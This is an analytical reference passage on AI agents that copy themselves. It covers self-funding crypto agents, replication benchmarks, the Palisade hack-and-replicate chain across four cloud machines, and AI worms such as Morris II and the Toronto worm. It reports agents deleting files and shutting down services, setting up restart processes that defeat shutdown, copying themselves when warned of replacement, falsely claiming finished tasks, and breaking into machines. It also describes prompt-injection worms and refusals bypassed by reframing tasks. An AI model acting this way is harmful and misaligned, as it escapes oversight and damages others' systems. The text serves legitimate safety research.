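Project Vend started with one agent, Claudius. Anthropic later added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, and a designer of T-shirts and other merchandise, Clothius. Each new agent needed its own instructions, tools and records but not its own copy of the model's weights, because one running model can serve many agents at once. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. Cash was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

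An operator can start thousands of agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveys investment services that use blockchains (public transaction records that many computers keep jointly). One service, Giza, had 30,000 agents managing about $6.9 million in November 2025, or roughly $230 each. But such counts can mislead. The survey found that most of the "agents" in this business do not trade autonomously, and that a blockchain records what an account did but not whether a person or a program started it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered under a shared identity scheme on three blockchains, but far fewer in actual use.

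An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, if its harness includes a tool for doing so. The model writes a task description, the harness starts a new record with it, and a second loop runs alongside the first. The sub-agent reports its result and then ends. In Andon Labs's businesses, a lead agent hands purchasing, customer messages and logistics to sub-agents.

All of this copying happens with permission. The operator chooses a harness that can start sub-agents and pays for every call they make, and the model's provider supplies the computers. Either can limit the number of copies. Blocking the account stops the lead agent and its sub-agents together, whereas a worm's copies have no shared account to block. A sub-agent is also a limited kind of copy, because the weights it uses stay on the provider's machines. Copying the weights to a new computer is harder, and researchers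 have tested it separately.

### Agents that pay their own way

An agent that earned its own money would not need an operator's account. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out two conditions for such an agent to last. First, its expected income has to cover its costs, which are model calls, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In symbols,

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

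Even a profitable agent disappears if the hosting company shuts down its only server. The second condition is therefore that the agent starts new copies faster than people remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

Cryptocurrency makes the first condition easier to meet, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls its money, and a program can hold a key without a legal identity or bank account. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet automates an agent without making it autonomous, since an administrator can still switch off the servers the agent runs on.

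Qu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that they had found only limited evidence that AI agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Promoters claim more than this. *Automaton*, a software project from early 2026, is advertised as "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve".

### Spore.fun

The best-known attempt is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power for cryptocurrency. Phala advertises agents that "evolve without human intervention". For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, collected the original agent's posts and transaction records, and interviewed two of the developers.

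Each agent combined a language model with a memory, a wallet and an account on the social network X. It ran in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. When it launched, the agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble, and the proceeds were meant to pay for its computing. If the agent's coins reached a total market value of $500,000, it could reproduce. If they did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent's program was supposed to shut it down.

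A child inherited a file of settings, such as how often to post and how to word its prompts, and the design called for random changes to them. All the agents used the same language model, so no child had altered weights. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who owned a parent's coins also voted on what its children should be like.

Under the reproduction rule, the original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone, but the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

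People were involved throughout. Buyers of the coins provided the money. Traders known as snipers, some of them automated, bought new agents' coins the moment the coins went on sale, and the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. The developers had a kill switch, and X could limit or suspend the agents' accounts, which would cut them off from potential buyers. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents in sealed hardware "sovereign" because not even the person who deployed them can extract their keys. At Spore.fun, the hardware protected the keys, but other people could still stop the agents in several ways.

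Adam and Eve show that little of the variation was inherited. They had identical code, but after a short time Adam was posting that its children should have no "human-interaction features", while Eve was posting that it welcomed suggestions from people. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the separate memories the two had built up from conversations on X. Tong then wrote a memo setting different rules for the two lines of descendants, so a person played a large part in passing the difference on to the next generation.

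### EternalSeedBox

A better-documented project from 2026, EternalSeedBox, uses no language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes it as a program that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and holds its own bitcoin. Every 12 hours it applies a fixed list of rules. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the other server in the fleet with the most money and lets its lease run out. Otherwise, if it has less than 30 days left, it extends the lease. If it can pay for another server and still keep a reserve of about 90 days, it rents one, installs a copy of itself there and gives the copy a wallet.

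The child gets 30 days of rent and 40% of the bitcoin that the parent has left after paying for it. Suppose the parent has enough for R days, 30 of them already prepaid. After the birth it has

R − 30 − 0.4(R − 60) = 0.6R − 6

days left. To keep 90 days, it must therefore start with 160. The child then gets the other 70 and cannot have a child of its own unless it receives more money.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program in a simulation with a private version of the Bitcoin network and a mock server-rental company. In one run, they gave the first server €10,000, and the fleet earned nothing. It grew to 33 servers within 25 days, but this only divided the same money among more servers, and the last one expired on day 153. At the simulated rent of €98 a month, €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

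In a second run, the fleet received simulated income and lasted 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their payment network lost about half of the transfers. They paused the income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers, because their workstation could not handle many more, and the run ended when the workstation crashed. The run is good evidence that the copying works, but it doesn't show that the servers could earn enough to cover their rent. Storage on the fleet costs about ten times the commercial rate, and Dogariu and Pouwelse leave the question of who would pay for it to later work.

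Each server inherits a number, called caution, that determines how large a reserve it keeps when it reproduces. The number changes slightly at random from parent to child. Less cautious servers had about 50% more offspring per day while they had income, and more cautious servers did not survive any better when the income stopped.

People would still have a lot of control over a real fleet. Somebody has to pay for the first server and choose the list of videos. Each server checks an online code repository every minute and installs any update it finds, so whoever controls the repository can reprogram the whole fleet.

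### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | Agent on an operator's account | Spore.fun agent | EternalSeedBox server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes, though often for less than a minute at a time. | Yes, with repairs by the developers. | Yes, in simulation. |
| Does it choose its own means? | Yes, within the tools and permissions it has. | Partly. It chose what to post, but fixed rules governed its coin and its offspring. | No. It follows a short list of rules. |
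| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | No. The operator pays. | Partly. It raised money by issuing a coin. | Partly. It rented its own servers, but the researchers supplied the income. |
| Does it set its own goals? | No. | No. | No. |
| Does it make a working copy? | Yes, when it starts a sub-agent, but the weights stay where they are. | Yes. | Yes. |
| Can the copy make copies? | Only if the harness gives it the tool to do so. | Yes. The family reached a fifth generation. | Yes, if it has enough money. |
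| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | Nearly all of it. The harness starts the copy and the provider runs the model. | Most of it. Phala ran the agents, and outside services handled the coins and posts. | Most of it. A company supplies a working server, and standard software moves the program and the money. |
| Are differences between copies inherited? | Usually not. A sub-agent reports its result and ends. | Changes to the settings would be, but Adam and Eve started with identical code. | Yes, in the caution number. |

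Agents that pay for the computers they run on differ from worms on the third question. A worm takes processor time from people who want to remove it, whereas an agent that pays rent is a customer, so the company that owns the computer has a reason to keep the agent running. But the company also knows which machine the agent is on and can end the lease.

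## Can an AI agent copy itself when told to?

Unlike a sub-agent, a copy that could outlast the original needs its own model. To make such a copy, an agent has to put the model's weights, the harness, and the copy's task instructions on another machine.

Most of the data an agent must copy is its model's weights. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them takes at least 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours over one a tenth as fast.

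An agent copies itself in four stages. It obtains a machine, transfers its files, starts the model and harness there, and checks that the copy responds. Starting the model can be difficult because a large model needs powerful graphics processors (GPUs), enough memory and the right versions of its supporting programs.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define success as "a running, separated copy" with the same functions as the original. "Separated" means the copy keeps working if the original stops. They therefore tested almost only models that anyone can download. If an agent built on a company's private model copies only its harness and not the model, the company can stop both the original and the copy by switching off one server.

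Researchers distinguish capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries when nobody has told it to). Most tests so far measure capability by telling the agent to copy itself.

### Testing the skills one at a time

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, divides self-copying into four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it there out of human control. It has 20 families of tasks, but the institute gives two figures for the number of individual tasks, 65 and 86. In different families, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, extracts weights from a guarded server, or tries to pass an identity check with a made-up photo ID.

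The institute ran seven leading models through simulated versions of these tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. A score above 50% is easier to reach than it looks, because the institute gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted the task as passed if at least one succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts will pass about half the time.

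Models did well where a website or program had a clear interface, for instance when renting a server or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic defences around the model weights or to set up a copy that would keep running. Models sometimes failed because they claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, or because they noticed that the setting was simulated and declined to go on, so the scores may understate what they could do.

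The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks models' performance on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it is a poor guide to those on sale at the end of 2026.

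An agent that has each skill needed to copy itself may still fail at the whole task, because a real attempt needs all of them in sequence. If an attempt had four stages and each worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attempt would work about 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score on tests of the separate skills would not show that a model could copy itself across the internet. The tests are more useful for ruling the ability out, since a model that fails an essential task probably can't copy itself.

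### Copying with access already granted

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole job at once. They built a simple harness, connected it to each of 32 models, and gave every resulting system ten attempts to start a copy of itself. Eleven succeeded at least once. The two best, built on Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times out of ten, though with so few attempts their true rates could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A system with a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough for a good home computer, managed it three times. (Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights.)

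The agent had little to do to obtain a machine, because the task description included the login details for a service that supplied one. The machine was a container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine, with its own GPU. The agent had to work out the rest, because Pan and colleagues gave it no procedure and left some necessary programs off the list of software to install. In one run, it guessed how to start the model on the new machine. When that failed, it read the relevant file to find out why, then searched the disk until it found the right program.

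A run counted as a success if the model and harness were running in the new container and answered a greeting. Pan and colleagues argue that such a copy could copy itself in turn, because it has everything the original had. That is plausible, but their main experiment did not test it.

Pan and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen2.5-72B, under harsher conditions. When the new machine had too little disk space, the agent deleted files there to make room. When other services were using the network connections it needed, the agent shut those services down. In another run, they told the agent to prevent anyone from stopping its program, and it set up a background process that restarted the program whenever they killed it.

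In another run, often cited as evidence of a drive to survive, the agent read a notice that a newer version was about to replace it, with an instruction to keep the system operating and preserve ongoing work during the upgrade. It made a complete copy of itself on another machine. Pan and colleagues describe this as copying without explicit instructions, and nobody told the agent to copy itself. But the notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the replacement, and making a copy is an obvious way to keep a system operating. The researchers also do not report how often these behaviors occurred, so the runs show what the agent could do under such orders but very little about what it would do without them.

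A copy that answers one greeting may be gone a minute later, so *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) adds persistence to the definition. The copy must last and be able to arise in different computing environments. *SOCK* grades persistence from 0 to 5. At level 0 the copy ends when the program that started it ends, at level 2 the computer relaunches it on a schedule, and at level 5 it is embedded in the hardware.

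In SOCK's tests, eight models attempted five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations. The tasks reached at most level 2. They required the agent to copy a program file or start a process, but not to copy model weights. The containers allowed about 10 megabytes of network traffic, less than a ten-thousandth of what copying Qwen3.5-122B would take. SOCK's definition is therefore more useful than its results, which only cover copying small programs.

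### The Palisade experiment

Until 2026, researchers either gave the agent access to the second machine or tested its hacking separately. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-copying together. They ran more than 1,000 trials.

In a typical trial, the agent ran in one container, and a second container held a web application that the researchers had written with one fairly easy flaw. The agent's task was to break in, obtain login details for the machine, and install a full working copy of a model and harness there. The researchers told the agent which target to attack but not what the flaw was. The harness approved every command automatically.

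Air and colleagues tracked each run through eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying, and counted a success when the installed model answered a request. For the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the record of the break-in would have used up too much of that limit.

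The table gives their results for the basic task. The last column adds the refusals back in.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
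| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The published success rates leave out every run in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring capability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, but it overstates how often the instruction leads to a copy. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33% of the runs they didn't refuse, but the Qwen model succeeded almost twice as often over all runs because it refused less often. Refusals are still weak protection. Air and colleagues found them inconsistent, and the Qwen models often complied when the researchers described the same task as a competition or a safety test.

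Copying was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model in the test, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. The other runs usually failed because it didn't transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 took control every time it tried and started the model in 26 runs, but the model answered in only six. Opus 4.6 failed in one run during the break-in and in six during the copying. The share of runs that produced a working copy therefore rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because Claude got better at moving and installing large models, which is routine work for the engineers who run them.

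Qwen3.5-122B's weak point was the handover between agents. It gained control in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of them, and in three of those 15 that agent could not find the model's files. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to overfull records and transfers that timed out, both of which better harnesses could fix.

### Four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

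Air and colleagues also tested chains, in which each copy has to make the next. In the containers, they saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B exactly as the agent had left it, restarted it, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

They then rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one, each time through a different kind of flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. The researchers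 stopped the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

This was the first demonstration of an AI agent breaking into a machine and installing a copy of itself that then did the same. It answers the question that Pan and colleagues left open. However, the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the instruction led to the next target. A completed chain also doesn't show how often chains succeed. This model's success rate in the containers was 33% per step, and at that rate three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

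### Whose weights did Claude copy?

The agents running on Claude and GPT copied a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, because they had no access to the weights of Claude or GPT, which stay on company servers. Air and colleagues placed Qwen's weights on the first machine and had the agents install them. Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working Qwen agent in 81% of attempts, the highest rate in the experiment.

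By the criteria in this reference, Claude copied Qwen but did not reproduce. Like von Neumann's constructor, it built a machine from blueprints, but they were another machine's. If the Qwen copies go on to attack further machines, they will rely on Qwen's skill, not Claude's, so Claude's 81% success rate applies only to the first step. Later steps would succeed at something like the 9% and 6% rates that Qwen3.5-122B achieved in its own chain.

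To reproduce, a Claude agent would have to get Claude's weights out of Anthropic's servers and then find hardware able to run them. Air and colleagues acknowledge both barriers. They included the Claude and GPT runs to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up, and that estimate does not depend on whose weights the agent moved.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main objection is that the experiment was too easy. Live in the Future, a technology site, points out that a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws, that the harness approved every command, and that the targets already had GPUs able to run the model. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find such machines.

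Air and colleagues concede nearly all of this. Their targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and they stored login details where a real application rarely would. Air and colleagues write that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs is "likely the primary bottleneck" outside the laboratory.

They reply that the experiment was mainly about what happens after a break-in, since other research already shows AI models getting better at hacking. The milestones support this emphasis, because the models differed far more in copying than in breaking in. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent with control of a suitable machine can install a working copy, but weak evidence about how often an agent would gain that control against real defences. A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan,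 Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of that question with an AI worm that looked for its own way through a test network of 33 machines.

A separate objection, from Hintze, is that covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because storing and running one takes so much hardware. Air and colleagues agree that a copying agent leaves visible traces, such as a huge transfer and a busy GPU, but doubt that anyone would react in time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security firm Mandiant reports that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. The agents also transferred files in several ways, so defenders could not look for one pattern.

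Both sides are partly right, because whether anyone would notice the copying depends on the machine. A transfer of 119 gigabytes would stand out in a dentist's office, but no computer there could run the model. A company with suitable GPUs probably moves files that large every week, so one more might pass unnoticed. The 10-day figure is less convincing because it describes intruders in general, many of whom try to hide and move little data. The Palisade experiment provides no evidence about detection, because nobody was monitoring the machines.

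Air and colleagues say that they trained no model for the task and did little to tune the harnesses, so their rates are not an upper limit. Two of the Qwen models that succeeded need only one large GPU, so more machines could host them.

### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Researchers have since tried to do without such GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic tested agents on ordinary computers and household devices. An agent with a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They judge that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

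Another test used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, set up to imitate Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other trial, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

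The imitation devices accepted connections without a login. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the operation from a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on them. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about the first two, because GLM-5.2, like Claude at Palisade, installed another model instead of copying itself, and it didn't have to break into the devices. His third objection is harder to defend, because getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware takes a lot of trial and error that nobody scripted.

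Zhou and Freeman estimated in October 2026 that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. A model that small could run on some of the machines it captured, so the objection that it copies something other than itself would no longer apply.

### The eight questions for agents that copy a model

| Question | Agents tested by Pan and colleagues | Qwen agents at Palisade | Claude and GPT agents at Palisade |
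|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes. | Yes, for three steps in a row. | Yes. |
| Does it choose its own means? | Yes. It worked out how to install and start the copy. | Yes. It found the flaw and chose how to move the files. | Yes. |
| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | No. The researchers supplied the machine. | Partly. It captured machines with GPUs, but the researchers had put them within reach. | No. It ran on its company's servers throughout. |
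| Does it set its own goals? | No. | No. Each copy received the researchers' instruction from the one before. | No. |
| Does it make a working copy? | Yes, in 11 of 32 systems. | Yes, with three of the four models. | No. It installed Qwen. |
| Can the copy make copies? | The main test stopped at one copy. | Yes. | The installed agent could copy Qwen, but not Claude or GPT. |
| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | Most of it. The researchers supplied the machine, the access and the basic software. | A good deal. The target supplied the GPU, the operating system and an easy way in. | A good deal. The researchers also supplied the weights to install. |
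| Are differences between copies inherited? | Not in the weights, which are identical. | Not in the weights. A change to the instruction would pass to later copies. | It had no copies of its own. |

The last row allows for inheritance outside the weights. In the Anthropic study, agents could leave notes for the next generation about problems they had installing the model. 华尔街见闻 reports that these notes raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. The later agents had the same weights as the earlier ones, so the improvement came from the notes.

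Passing on the goal as text also makes self-copying agents less reliable than worms, because each new copy of an agent reads the instruction afresh and may refuse it, while a copy of a worm runs its code. In Palisade's container tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of its 114 runs at the second step of the chain, but in 327 of 421 runs at the third step, even though its weights were the same.

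## Can an AI worm keep itself running on captured machines?

An AI worm is a worm that uses a language model to choose how to spread. Each copy needs a host and access to a running model, but most computers cannot run a good model. Every target in the chain that Air and colleagues ran already had a suitable GPU, which a worm outside the laboratory would have to find for itself.

How an AI worm keeps itself running depends on what it carries from host to host. It can carry a short text that other people's AI agents read and repeat, a program that calls a model on a remote server, or a model's weights, which it runs on the machines it captures.

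### A text that agents repeat

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced the idea in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) with a worm they called Morris II, after the worm of 1988. The worm was a passage of text in an email. It spread through assistants that search a user's stored messages before drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved the infected email, the passage led the model to copy the passage into its reply. The recipient's assistant stored that reply and could retrieve it later. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the worm on assistants they had set up themselves, not on public email.

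Morris II works much like the recipe file with a hidden instruction, except that an AI assistant opens the file. The email service delivers the text, the assistant copies it, and the assistant's owner pays for the model, so the worm does not break into any computer. Morris II is an AI worm only in a loose sense because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the language model in such a worm is mainly the environment or the target and does not plan the attack.

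A malicious text has more ways to persist in agents that run all day and keep their own files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. In a controlled test with five language models, a single message was enough to start the spread. The infected agent saved the text in its own configuration, where it survived restarts, and sent it to every new agent it encountered. The attack also worked on another program, Hermes Agent, so the weakness probably comes from the way people build such agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that also spreads between different agent programs, through the files they save, without anyone clicking anything.

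A text worm does not have to find computing power, but it depends entirely on agents that other people run. An owner can delete the text or switch the agent off. An email service can filter out messages that contain it, and the company behind the model can train the model to ignore instructions in incoming material. Such training helps but is not reliable, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*.

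### A program that calls a distant model

An agent can also copy itself to a new machine without copying its model. *Personality self replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that text files totaling around 50 kilobytes define an OpenClaw agent. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up more than two million times as much space. With the text files and the harness, a copy could run on almost any computer and keep calling the same model. It could even use a company's best model, whose weights it has no way to obtain.

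But each copy needs access to an account with the company that runs the model, and the company can block that account. Sub-agents have the same weakness. A worm that stole access keys, as Shai-Hulud did, could switch between accounts, and the company would have to find and block them all. Guan and colleagues expect that future AI worms could use stolen keys and rented cloud computers this way. They left this ability out of their own worm to show that it could work without it.

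### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published their results in June 2026. Their worm uses an open-weight model, which they do not name, small enough to run on a single GPU. When the worm captures a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there, and copies on weaker machines then use that model remotely. A captured camera, for instance, needs only enough computing power to send questions to the model and act on the answers.

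The test network had no outside connection and consisted of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Five of the machines counted as GPU machines. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one known weakness, such as outdated software or a default password. They ran the experiment 15 times, and each run lasted a week and started with one copy of the worm.

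On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. In two runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

The worm broke into 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues give the figure as 73.8%, which news reports rounded to nearly three-quarters. That percentage matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had found the weakness.

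Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most failures came from mistakes in the attack code, after the model had chosen a suitable method. Other copies then tried the same machine, reasoning from scratch, so having many copies made up for individual errors.

Unlike the Morris worm, the Toronto worm devised an attack for each machine, and it could exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Three machines had such flaws, from April and May 2026. When given published information about them, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues therefore say that fixing one flaw would not stop the worm, whereas it would have stopped WannaCry.

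The worm had more help with copying than the agents that Pan and colleagues tested, which had to work out the installation for themselves. The worm's model kept making mistakes when it installed its own software, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools to carry out the usual steps and left the model to handle whatever went wrong. With these tools, the worm started a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled.

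### Whose GPUs ran the model?

In the week-long runs, every copy of the worm called a model on a shared pool of GPUs instead of running one on a captured machine. Guan and colleagues set the runs up this way because they had 30 GPUs and wanted to simulate several networks at once. When the worm captured one of the five GPU machines, it started extra copies as if it had gained computing power, but it did not have to install the model there.

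Guan and colleagues separately tested the missing step, installing the model and starting a copy that used it, on machines with real GPUs. The worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

Together, the two experiments make it likely that such a worm could sustain itself, but no worm in either experiment ran for a week on the computing power it had captured. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines captured, because a copy that fails to install the model can keep using one installed earlier. They concede that a worm starting from a single GPU might spread more slowly.

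They also say that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, which is true once several captured machines are running the model. But in a network like theirs, if an administrator disconnected the five GPU machines and the machine where the worm started, all the other copies would have no model to call. Those copies would remain on their hosts but could not plan another attack.

### How outside experts judged it

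Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told reporters that "you have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this", according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Guan and colleagues are more optimistic in the team's summary. They call their network a worst case, because every machine could reach every other, and say that even basic divisions within a network would substantially limit the worm. The test machines also had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection.

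Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, had one main reservation, which was that these defences were missing. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports his view that monitoring and login checks in a real company could greatly change the outcome. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and may set off alarms by doing odd things.

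Others were more worried. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, considered the result "bigger than Mythos" because anyone can download the kind of model the worm used. Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had alarmed security teams two months earlier. The Toronto computer scientist David Lie called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Lie was not on the team but had commented on the paper before it came out.

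A worm that carries its own model has to move large files, which defenders may notice. O'Reilly warned that the defenders' advantage will shrink as models get smaller. Zhou and Freeman note that instead of sending the files from victim to victim, the worm could download the weights again from a public site, which would look more like ordinary use.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether defenders would notice the worm. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and it left recognizable traces, such as the use of the same stolen passwords on many machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the results as better evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate undetected. It adds that isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws would still interrupt the spread.

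### Fifteen television boxes

The Toronto worm needs at least one machine with a good GPU. Zhou and Freeman studied whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. They got a model to run on eight of nine types of hardware. They also bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no single box had enough memory for the model they chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman split the model so that each box ran a piece of it.

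Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. If an attack needed 300 replies of 200 tokens each, in line with the hundreds of calls per target in Toronto, writing them would take nearly two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports a similar estimate from Zhou and Freeman of a day or more per copy.

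A model split in this way resembles a PARC worm, whose segments ran on several Altos at once. But each PARC segment had a complete program, while each television box holds only part of the model. If someone unplugs one box, the model stops until another box takes over the missing part.

Capturing insecure household devices, which are plentiful, would give a worm many places to survive but very little capacity to reason. People remotely controlled Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand television boxes. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre GPUs. The Toronto team had 30 GPUs for its experiments, though these were not necessarily H100s.

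Zhou and Freeman say an AI worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. It would still depend on the devices' owners for power and on their internet providers for a connection. It would send large files between devices that do not normally communicate, and a provider could detect this traffic and quarantine the devices.

### What Anthropic ran and what it forecast

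Zhou and Freeman owned the television boxes, connected them and set up the model themselves to show that the hardware was sufficient, so no program captured the boxes. They tested spreading separately, with GLM-5.2 and the eight imitation Android devices, and they treat the success rate as an upper bound because those devices required no login. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes their conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

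A worm that runs on household devices is therefore an extrapolation from separate tests. The extrapolation assumes that a small model will learn to do what GLM-5.2 did, that it will get past real logins, and that it will work well enough at the speed a group of television boxes can run it. Zhou and Freeman's forecast for the end of 2026 covers only the first assumption, and according to the Dispute Index, they call even that forecast a rough estimate.

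Critics focused on the gap between the tests and the warning. According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the headline's claim. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models gain dangerous abilities.

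Kurtzer's objection is fair for the Android test, which left out the break-in. It is less convincing for the study as a whole, because the small models failed to complete the cycle even under these easy conditions, and Zhou and Freeman reported the failure. The tests with real hardware also show, more narrowly, that cheap devices can run a useful model, though slowly.

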